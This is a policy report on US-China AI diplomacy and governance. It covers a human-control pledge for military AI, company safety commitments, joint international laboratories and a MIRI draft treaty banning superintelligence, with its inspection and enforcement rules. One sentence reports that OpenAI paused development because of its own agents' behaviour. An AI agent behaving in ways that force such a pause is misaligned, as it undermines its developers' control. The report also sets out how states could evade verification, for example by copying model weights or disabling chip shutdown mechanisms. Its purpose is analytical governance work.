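Rediff (2026) compares Bessent's statement with a similar report of Xi's words from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Xi's words cover civilian as well as military AI but commit him to little beyond further talks, while Bessent's are narrower and more definite. Both could be honest summaries of the same conversation. But if China later let AI direct an attack by itself, the United States could cite only its own Treasury Secretary's televised statement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*,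 no written statement after the talks included the agreement. The 2024 promise was also brief, but both governments had put it in writing.

Bessent's wording shifted during the interview. He first referred to "any military decisions", which would require a person to take part each time an AI system selected a target. He ended by saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could satisfy that by approving an operation in the morning, even if AI then chose every target for the rest of the day. The second wording would allow much of what armies want from autonomous weapons, while the first would rule it out.

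Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. They have not defined a major military action, said how anyone would monitor compliance, or named a consequence for a breach. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

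Monitoring would be difficult even if the two sides wanted it. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it cannot show whether a person approved a drone's target before the drone fired. Fear of retaliation cannot make a side keep its promise if nobody would notice a breach. An army also gains more from breaking a promise to have people approve targets than from breaking one about nuclear launch, because a weapon that does not wait for a person can react faster.

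### What both governments went on doing

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was tightening the controls while he prepared for the talks. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent said afterwards that the Nvidia H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence.

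Military programmes continued too. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September, five days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Liao told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act before its adversaries can. If each military is trying to act faster than the other, waiting for human approval will put it at a disadvantage.

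Trump has openly refused to slow AI development. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. He also said he was not "looking to open it up" to China, which is a bad sign for inspections.

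In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump then told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. At a press conference on 20 November, he announced "joint guardrails" with China and added that "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes that has a strong reason to break a promise of restraint. Trump may have said this partly for effect, but Beijing has to plan for the possibility that he meant it.

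China's public statements are more favourable to joint rules. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said on 23 October that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role. These positions may be sincere, but a country that is behind also gains from any rule that slows the leader.

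None of these actions broke a promise. The September agreement did not mention chips, and a new military command can keep humans involved in its decisions. Both states could keep these promises without changing their plans, so the promises have hardly tested whether either state would defect.

### Whether such promises help

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. If the two states are in a trust dilemma, each needs to learn that the other also fears losing control of AI, and they could learn this through regular meetings between the same officials.

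There is some historical support for this. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled, and used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any nuclear accident that might risk war, and in 1972 they signed their first agreements limiting nuclear arsenals. The earlier steps did not prevent the later ones, but they may not have caused them either, since both could have come from a shared fear of war.

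The case against these promises is that making them requires almost no sacrifice and breaking them brings almost no penalty. Bessent himself said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which implies that it requires neither side to give up an advantage. A hotline is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China had no duty to take the call and faced no formal penalty for refusing it. The September summit produced another agreement to improve military crisis communications, which suggests that both sides know the existing ones are inadequate.

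The incident channel seems the more useful of the two recent promises. After a real accident, the country responsible would usually want to use it, because if it stayed silent, the other side could mistake the accident for an attack. Countries have no similar incentive to keep the promise on military autonomy. Soldiers would feel the most pressure to break it during a war, when the other side would be least able to check whether it was being kept and least likely to believe assurances that it was.

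### What companies promised

Companies have made longer and more specific promises. In July 2023, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score all 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on what they had publicly disclosed.

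OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that said nothing about it would also get zero. But a rival deciding whether to rely on the promise would have the same public information as the researchers, and could not tell that company from one that had done nothing.

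The study also does not compare the signatories with similar companies that made no promise, so it cannot show how much of the good behaviour the commitments caused. Companies have their own reasons to test a product before selling it. The low score for weight security is consistent with companies doing most where the work is visible or profitable, though the measure also gives more credit for visible work.

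The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later, came closer to a promise of restraint. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to state the threshold at which a risk would become intolerable. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. But the companies set their own thresholds, and the text did not name anyone to decide whether a model had crossed one.

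The duty to publish a framework was easy to check. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, counted twelve published policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* of March 2025, a month after the deadline. That left eight of the twenty signatories without one, including the three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline with a draft and said it would finish the policy within three months, but took about six. A compliance rate of 60% is not encouraging for a task that mostly involves writing a document. Still, the deadline seems to have had some effect, since several companies published their first framework shortly before it.

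### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had made the clearest promise to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company said that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace.

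This is probably the most informative case so far, because keeping the promise could have put Anthropic at a disadvantage. As far as is publicly known, the promise never forced Anthropic to pause. The company withdrew it while competition was intense, and no outsider had the power to object. Anthropic's explanation also fits the theory closely, since the new policy keeps the option of pausing mainly for when pausing alone would harm the company least. The policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks are intolerable, which made no exception for companies in a close race. Anthropic could perhaps answer that it judges a risk by what its rivals would do anyway.

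Anthropic arguably didn't defect, since it changed its own policy openly and gave reasons. An open withdrawal does less harm than secret cheating because the others can adjust, but the result is much the same for anyone who had relied on the pause. Nobody had offered Anthropic restraint in return for its original promise, so the case shows how a one-sided promise fails and is weaker evidence about mutual ones.

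Companies sometimes pause without having promised each other that they would. OpenAI did so in September 2026 because of the behaviour of its own agents. Such a scare may restrain a developer more than any pledge, but rivals cannot base plans on it, and the restraint may not last once the developer thinks it has fixed the problem.

### The White House Accord

The newest company promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports.

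The external auditor is the most promising part, since under the earlier White House commitments outsiders had to rely on what companies chose to disclose. Its value will depend on who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether anyone publishes the findings. An auditor also needs a standard to audit against, and the accord sets no common limit on what the companies may build, so a company could pass every audit while developing AI as fast as before. The accord is about two months old, so it has no record of compliance yet, and it includes no Chinese company.

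Companies are also an imperfect guide to how states would behave. In some respects they have more to fear from breaking a promise, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against an American company that deceives consumers, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Governments face neither threat when they break promises to each other. But a company in a crowded market can do little about a rival that cheats, whereas the United States and China can each retaliate by restricting chip or mineral exports or by expanding their own AI programmes. Two governments that could see each other's largest projects might therefore keep a promise that companies would not, though neither has yet offered the other that kind of access.

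## Neutral sites and joint international laboratories

Rival states could watch each other's most advanced AI work if they moved all of it to a shared laboratory. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) gives the most complete design for such a laboratory.

### One laboratory and a moratorium everywhere else

Under MAGIC, a treaty would give one consortium the sole right to train AI models above a set amount of compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than outside estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans. The consortium would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to redesign them so that researchers could understand how they work and predict their capabilities. It would build stronger models only after proving the earlier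 ones safe.

The site would be among the most secure on Earth. Its sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks. Staff would know only their own part of the work, accept monitoring of their private lives and face prison for leaking secrets. As evidence that a big project can keep secrets, Hausenloy and colleagues cite the wartime Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. This is a poor example for a laboratory that rivals would share. The project kept its secret from the public, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

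States would join for the benefits. The first would be scientific results, perhaps medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share once the laboratory has them. As many states as possible would join the moratorium, but only a small, vetted group of researchers would work on the most advanced systems. Most members would therefore give up advanced AI at home in return for results from a laboratory they could not enter.

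Hausenloy and colleagues devote very little of their design to neutrality. They ask for a "geopolitically and geographically neutral and secure location", and in a footnote they suggest a country like Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both powers. They would also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though this would be somewhat less secure.

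### Why the site depends on the moratorium

If the laboratory opens in Singapore but the moratorium fails, the United States and China could each send a few hundred researchers while letting their companies keep training AI at home. Each would share in the laboratory's results without giving anything up. Neutral territory is usually what states had been competing over, as in Antarctica, where they agreed to keep their forces off the continent. But a state can build AI anywhere it has enough chips and power.

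*Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals that includes the joint laboratory MAGIC, states that the laboratory would avoid a race "thanks to the global compute cap". Each member would order its own cloud companies to block training runs above the limit, and the members would check on one another. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore have authority over the companies meant to stop it.

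Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address how to enforce the ban or whether states would accept it, but they propose one penalty. Members would deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to any state that stayed out or broke the rules. This could hurt China, which still buys foreign chips, but would hardly hurt the United States, because American companies design most advanced chips.

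The laboratory could even make cheating more rewarding. Its researchers might look for ways to get the same capability from smaller models, and a state that learned the method could apply it to a much larger model at home. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the laboratory to vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. Without vetting, good research at the laboratory would raise w, the probability in the earlier game that a cheating state wins permanently. But withholding the best work from member states would give them a reason to keep their own programmes.

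### Laboratories without a ban

Later designs mostly drop the moratorium. Brundage's essay *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, from about the end of 2024, proposes a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and run together. A coalition of companies and countries would first build data centres secure enough to stop even a determined state from stealing a model, then work on safety, and only then pool their efforts to build AI well beyond human level.

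Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, wants the United States to lead a coalition at first, alongside close allies and the countries that make chips or chip equipment. He thinks the coalition could not put off the question of China for long, but he does not claim to have solved it. His proposal would not necessarily outlaw rival projects. He expects the coalition to stay ahead of them by having more chips and talent, which would let it slow down if a safety problem arose. However, it could slow down only as far as its lead allowed, and it might not know how large that lead was.

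To build trust, members would contribute gradually. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3%. This fits the repeated game well, since a member that cheats over a 1% contribution gains little and loses all later cooperation. This deterrent weakens as the AI gets close to giving its owner a decisive advantage, because there is less future cooperation to lose. Brundage also worries that a member with a secret project could vote to slow the shared one while it caught up. He tentatively suggests letting randomly chosen people with no stake in any project make some of the decisions.

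He accepts that the plan might fail as the Baruch Plan did. He sees two reasons for hope: AI began in private companies rather than in governments, and the chip supply chain has bottlenecks that nuclear weapons production lacks. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of one essential machine.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) have a different aim in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published that November by Oxford's AI governance initiative. Their plan is for "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent and resources but too little of either to keep up alone, and it excludes the United States and China. They fear that such countries will come to depend on American or Chinese models that a foreign government could cut off. Members would pool chips, data and researchers in a few core facilities, run by managers who answer to the member states.

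This partnership would not ban anything. If it succeeded, it would add another frontier developer that any later agreement on restraint would have to inspect. Abecassis and colleagues expect it to give its members more influence over international rules, which is plausible because a country with a frontier programme has something to trade in negotiations. But they acknowledge that much of the hardware would come from American companies, so the US government could slow the project at any time. They also project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028.

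Their case on talent is weaker than it sounds. They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count would include an Indian-born researcher who has lived in California for twenty years and may not want to leave.

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two governments merge a leading AI company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, to create the best AI laboratory in the world. Each country would receive its own version of the same model. As long as the joint laboratory stayed ahead, neither country would need to fear what the other was doing alone. The paper rejects a ban because it would deprive both countries of AI's civilian benefits. It also rejects a simple promise to share models, since either country could secretly build a better model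 and hand over an inferior one.

However, a secret project could start from everything the joint laboratory had learned and add to it. Goldstein and Salib also want the United States and China to split inference compute roughly equally, since a model is of little use without chips to run it. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the United States had AI compute equivalent to 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and China had the equivalent of 231,000. To equalise the two, the United States would have to give China about 424,000 H100s' worth of compute, or wait while China added about 848,000, nearly four times what it had. The American president boasts of leading China by a year, so either seems unlikely.

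| | MAGIC | CERN for AI | Bridge-power partnership | Joint US-China laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | A neutral country, perhaps Singapore | Undecided, possibly several sites | A few core facilities | Undecided |
| Owner | A consortium of states | Companies and countries, legal form undecided | Member states | Both governments back a merged company |
| Staff | Vetted international researchers | Members' own experts | Researchers from member countries, including those now abroad | Leading American and Chinese researchers |
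| Control | Member states | American leadership at first, with wider voting later | Appointed managers under state oversight | Both governments |
| National projects | Banned above the limit | Absorbed gradually, with some rivals remaining | Continue, with a new competitor | Continue, but expected to fall behind |

### Switzerland and Singapore as hosts

Singapore's neutrality is mainly commercial. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened laboratories there and that China's Tencent has increased its investment. Companies value Singapore's stable rules and its willingness to deal with everyone. But no treaty obliges other states to respect this neutrality, and Singapore lets the US Navy use its bases under an agreement renewed in 2019.

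China and the United States have both already imposed restrictions that affect Singapore. Manus, an AI company with Chinese roots, moved its headquarters there in mid-2025 and sold itself to Meta for $2 billion that December. Beijing tried to block the sale and, in April 2026, ordered the companies to undo it on the grounds that Manus still had a presence in China. In June the US government barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Mythos model. A joint laboratory would need Chinese researchers and American chips, and both would remain subject to their home governments' controls in Singapore. One executive told Ang that researchers at some of his Chinese customers cannot leave China without informing the government.

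Switzerland has a stronger legal claim, since the European powers recognised its permanent neutrality and guaranteed its territory in 1815. In Swissinfo's *A ‘neutral’ hub for artificial intelligence in the Swiss Alps*, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer of ETH Zurich considers it a credible host for international AI research because it is neutral, outside the European Union and home to the UN's European headquarters. She adds that rivalry between major powers has made cooperation harder. The "politically neutral" laboratory in the article, Lab42 in Davos, is much smaller than MAGIC. It has about a dozen researchers, relies on donations, and is neutral in the sense that it is independent of big companies and foreign governments.

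The 1815 guarantee of Swiss neutrality would not usefully cover an AI site. The United States and China were not parties to it, and it concerns Swiss territory in wartime rather than who may use a laboratory. A neutral AI site would need its own treaty, in which both powers promised not to attack it, seize it or cut off its supply of chips, and the host promised to treat both powers alike. Unless other states committed to act against a breach, these promises would be unenforced too.

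Political conflict can disrupt a joint laboratory even on neutral soil. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, and Russian physicists lost access to a machine that they could not replicate at home. Expulsion might be a weaker penalty at a joint AI laboratory, because the expelled member might already have copied the technology it joined to obtain.

### What a location can change

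*5 Plan A scenarios*, an informal post by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that a joint project would be easier to monitor because there is only one project to watch and all sides have access to it. The post also warns that disputes would be hard to settle and that choosing a location would be difficult, because physical control of the site would be so valuable. Inspecting every chip at a joint site in Singapore would not show what was happening at a data centre in Virginia or Guizhou.

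A joint laboratory is also easier to stop. Large data centres depend on transformers, generators and cooling systems, and an attacker who disables these can take a whole cluster offline. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recounts that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. The laboratory's members could make it possible to stop the work without damaging the site by setting the chips to run only while both governments approved, but either government could then also stop the work over an unrelated matter, such as a tariff dispute.

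The host has power over the site because it controls the roads, the electricity supply and the courts. Brookings warns that countries hosting American data centres may use their laws to demand access, and that they gain leverage because moving a data centre is so expensive. Both warnings apply here too. An agreement with the host also cannot guarantee physical safety, since a great power could land troops. Remote shutdown, and encryption keys that the members hold separately, would make the site less worth capturing. An invasion would also be obvious within hours, so a state that wanted the model would probably prefer to copy it quietly.

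### A member copies the weights and leaves

Suppose the United States and China run a laboratory in Singapore under MAGIC's rules. If one of them decided to break out, it would first need a copy of the weights. A strict limit on outgoing data would help, since a one-terabyte model would take about three months to transfer at one megabit per second. But the limit would not stop an insider who bribed a guard and carried the weights out on a portable drive. Brundage wants security so tight that nobody could remove the weights without a visible series of decisions involving many people. That would be difficult to maintain if some of the staff were working for a government that wanted the weights.

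Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the other members may not notice. The defector therefore has no reason to leave at once. It can stay for months, collect new results, vote for delays and prepare its chips at home.

When the defecting country is ready, it runs the model. MAGIC's limit applies to training, so members would still have large, lawful data centres for everyday AI services. If each copy of the model needed 16 chips, a country with 231,000 H100 equivalents could run more than 14,000 copies and use them for AI research. One enormous training run might expose the defector, but thousands of small experiments below the limit probably would not.

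Eventually the others find out. They can close the laboratory and stop selling the defector chips, but it keeps its copy of the weights and the chips it already has. Their best response is probably to take the weights themselves and race. They would then have the same model, so the defector's lead would be its months of preparation and any advantage in chips. Copying and leaving is therefore much more attractive to the United States than to China, on the figures for October 2025. China could foresee this and might refuse to join, however neutral the host was.

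Brundage suggests dividing up the laboratory's technical secrets to limit the "blast radius" of any one defector, though he admits that too much of this could make it impossible to win outsiders' trust. MAGIC's slow start would also make theft less valuable at first, because nobody gains much by stealing a model no better than existing ones, but the temptation would grow as the laboratory succeeded.

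### Data centres within a rival's reach

Very few proposals explicitly call for an AI zone with neutrality guaranteed by treaty. MAGIC's brief remarks on location come close, but they don't include a treaty guarantee, and no government appears to have taken them up. Proposals for rivals to put their computing power where the other side can reach it are nearly as rare, and people have debated them mostly in blog posts and online forums.

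The main proposal for neutral sites is Plan A in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040 through a deal between the United States and China. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* says the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would work only while the rival kept sending encrypted "continue" messages. If China caught the United States cheating, it would stop the messages and destroy the data centres in Mongolia, and the United States could do the same in Canada. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that using third countries would allow this to happen "bloodlessly" and without a world war.

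Location matters here because a Chinese threat to bomb an evacuated building in Mongolia is more credible than a threat to bomb one in Texas, though nobody would be bound to carry it out. Both powers might also use the threat for other purposes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that a country whose economy relied less on AI chips could gain by destroying everyone's.

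The host countries may not agree in any case. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign countries. Canada would have to accept that its closest ally might one day bomb its territory, and would presumably want a great deal in return.

Copying is a problem for this plan too. Forethought expects a defector to send out its weights and research just before the rival destroys its data centres, which would give it a head start in rebuilding. The defector might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips, or it could fly in troops to defend the site. Forethought suggests banning each country from having any military presence in or near the country that hosts its data centres. That would keep the data centres open to attack, but a defector could still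 send the weights out over a cable.

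## A ban backed by inspection and penalties: the MIRI draft agreement

A ban could start with the data centres that already exist, whereas a shared laboratory, or a data centre within a rival's reach, would have to be built first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for such a ban, with a commentary on each. Barnett took his compute cap from this MIRI draft. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

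### What the parties would give up

Each party promises under Article I not to build or deploy superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the parties would treat any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build it, even if the accused state said it had another purpose.

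The limits themselves are in FLOP:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may run it without telling the coalition |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports it in advance, uses only approved methods and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may run it |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may run it |

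Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they set a low limit on training compute instead. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about three times the limit to train. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, says that about 30 models, beginning with GPT-4, took more than ten times the limit. The coalition could not recall the models already on people's computers, so it would forbid only large amounts of further training of those models.

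Either country's inspector can refuse a training run in the middle band, so a Chinese official could block an American company's modest new model, and vice versa. The coalition's technical staff can make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars, but either government can veto these exceptions too.

Article VIII restricts research because better methods would otherwise weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues use the slowest of the rates given earlier, at which the compute needed falls threefold each year, but progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years' progress at that rate. The restrictions would cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over small sites, and better AI chips. Research on applications such as drug discovery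 would stay legal. Where the coalition prohibits a line of research outright, governments may not fund, publish or teach it, so a university seminar on it could put a country in breach.

An earlier draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation of 2023, also centred on a global compute cap. It included a joint safety laboratory as well, which made it closer to MAGIC than MIRI's draft is. MIRI's draft has no such laboratory and relies on detailed rules for finding chips, limiting research and, as a last resort, using force.

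### Counting the chips

Under Article V, governments register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Big data centres can stay where they are, under their present owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely. Governments update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

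The reason for starting at 16 is the time a cheat would need:

| Cluster, in H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When monitoring should have begun | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Harder still below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

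The timetable in the table comes from an appendix and conflicts with the treaty text. Article V gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but the appendix allows two years for the smallest. A government following the appendix in good faith could therefore be in technical breach for about twenty months, which would make it harder to identify governments that are cheating.

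Smuggling is another problem. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Someone with 1,000 of these chips in a hidden building, 1% of the lower estimate, could reach the limit in twelve days.

For new chips, Article VI relies on the tracking from factory to registered site described earlier. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and China doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the nuclear inspections that Taiwan accepts through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

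Article VII covers how the chips are used. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and re-run some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

### What inspectors could find

Some of this could begin at once. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that inspectors could visit known data centres, count the chips and install cameras with existing technology. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because distributed training lets many small sites do the work of one large one.

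Less intrusive methods need more work. Inspectors could estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to servers around the world, but a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the responses. Inspectors could also let chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128 but only slowly with anything outside. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions but would be of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart considered this especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology. They also thought engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-proof monitoring processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on governance mechanisms built into chips and expected robust versions to take another two to five years.

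Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible for many agreements even at short notice, although most of the methods they review need years of research. They reconcile these findings by assuming that physical access can substitute for technology, but states tend to resist such access because it exposes their secrets. Article VII of the draft agreement allows lighter inspection of sensitive military and intelligence sites, which may be necessary to get states to sign, but those sites are also where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

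Governments would look for undeclared sites using satellite images, power data and sales records. They might inspect every aluminium smelter, since a smelter uses about as much electricity as a large data centre. Such searches would not work for small sites, because 100 H100 chips, at 700 watts each, draw only about 70 kilowatts, which many ordinary factories could easily hide.

Research is harder to monitor than hardware. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to monitor research, from whistleblowers to sting operations. He cites an analysis of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind them with less computing power than 8 H100 chips provide. The agreement would let anyone own twice that much without inspection. However, many ideas that work in small experiments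 fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked at scale.

A team that had secretly developed a new training method might be tempted to use it in a registered data centre. Scher therefore wants inspectors, or trusted software, to check the code of monitored training runs for methods that nobody had published before the ban. Finding one would suggest that illegal research had taken place. The check would also stop the team from using the largest clusters, though it could not stop the team from using its method on hidden chips.

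AI researchers and engineers can also help expose a covert project. The top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and a reasonable estimate for everyone who could help advance frontier AI is in the tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Scher rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as the best ways to find a covert project. He models rewards for whistleblowers on an American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement offers whistleblowers and their families asylum but not money, because a government might see payment as bribing its citizens to betray it.

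A legal ban would also deter many researchers before any inspections began. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If progress fell in proportion, even at 10% it would take ten years of illegal work to achieve what one year does now.

He remains unsure whether countries could verify research restrictions well enough. Secret data centres are the hardest problem, especially once AI can do AI research. A covert project would then need only chips, not experts who might reveal it, and inspectors would have to rely on their weakest method, finding small clusters.

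### Who would punish the United States or China

An Executive Council governs the agreement, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Both must approve all its positive decisions.

If American analysts noticed unusual heat from a disused smelter in Guizhou, Washington could ask Beijing for an explanation. Beijing would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. If the answer was unconvincing, Washington could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. China would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval, but the Council could not approve the visit without China's vote, and the draft does not stop an accused member from voting on its own case. China could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement, an order to surrender chips, or a call for sanctions.

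In another version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of a 15-member council can order a challenge inspection. The council includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Inspectors could then go to Nevada over American objections. This would make cheating riskier, but it would also make the United States or China much less likely to sign.

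In the version with two members, Article XII lets any party get round a deadlock by acting alone if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it should start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both powers have a veto. If these fail, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and why, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat is over. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured attack of this kind.

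The agreement permits enforcement but does not require it. As MIRI points out, signatories have no duty to enforce the ban on countries outside the agreement and need only help, or not hinder, those who do. Article XII does not oblige anyone to punish a signatory either. Despite its long list of penalties, the agreement is therefore still an unenforced guarantee for the two leading powers. The promise not to retaliate is also unenforced, and it would be hard to keep. If a Chinese missile hit a data centre in Texas, an American president would dispute the evidence behind the strike and probably hit back.

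Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understood the danger to be willing to use limited force. This may be true of a strike on a weaker country. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to respond with. It is much less believable that one nuclear power would strike another. Katzke and Futerman would not see this as a problem, because they think penalties are unnecessary if verification is good. But Scher and colleagues call deterrence core to the agreement's effectiveness, so by their own account it matters.

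The penalties are more convincing against countries other than the United States and China. A country that refused to join would have trouble buying AI chips or the machines to make them, though it might still rent computing power in a monitored data centre abroad. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, the United States and China would both want to stop it, so the unanimity rule would not prevent them from acting. The two would then seem to be enforcing the ban on the rest of the world while relying on trust and inspection between themselves.

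Article XV lets a party leave with 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or destroy its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and after leaving it remains open to attack under Article XII. No state planning a breakout would give such notice. At the speeds in the table, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run 100 times the limit in about twelve days. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and built its weapons despite sanctions.

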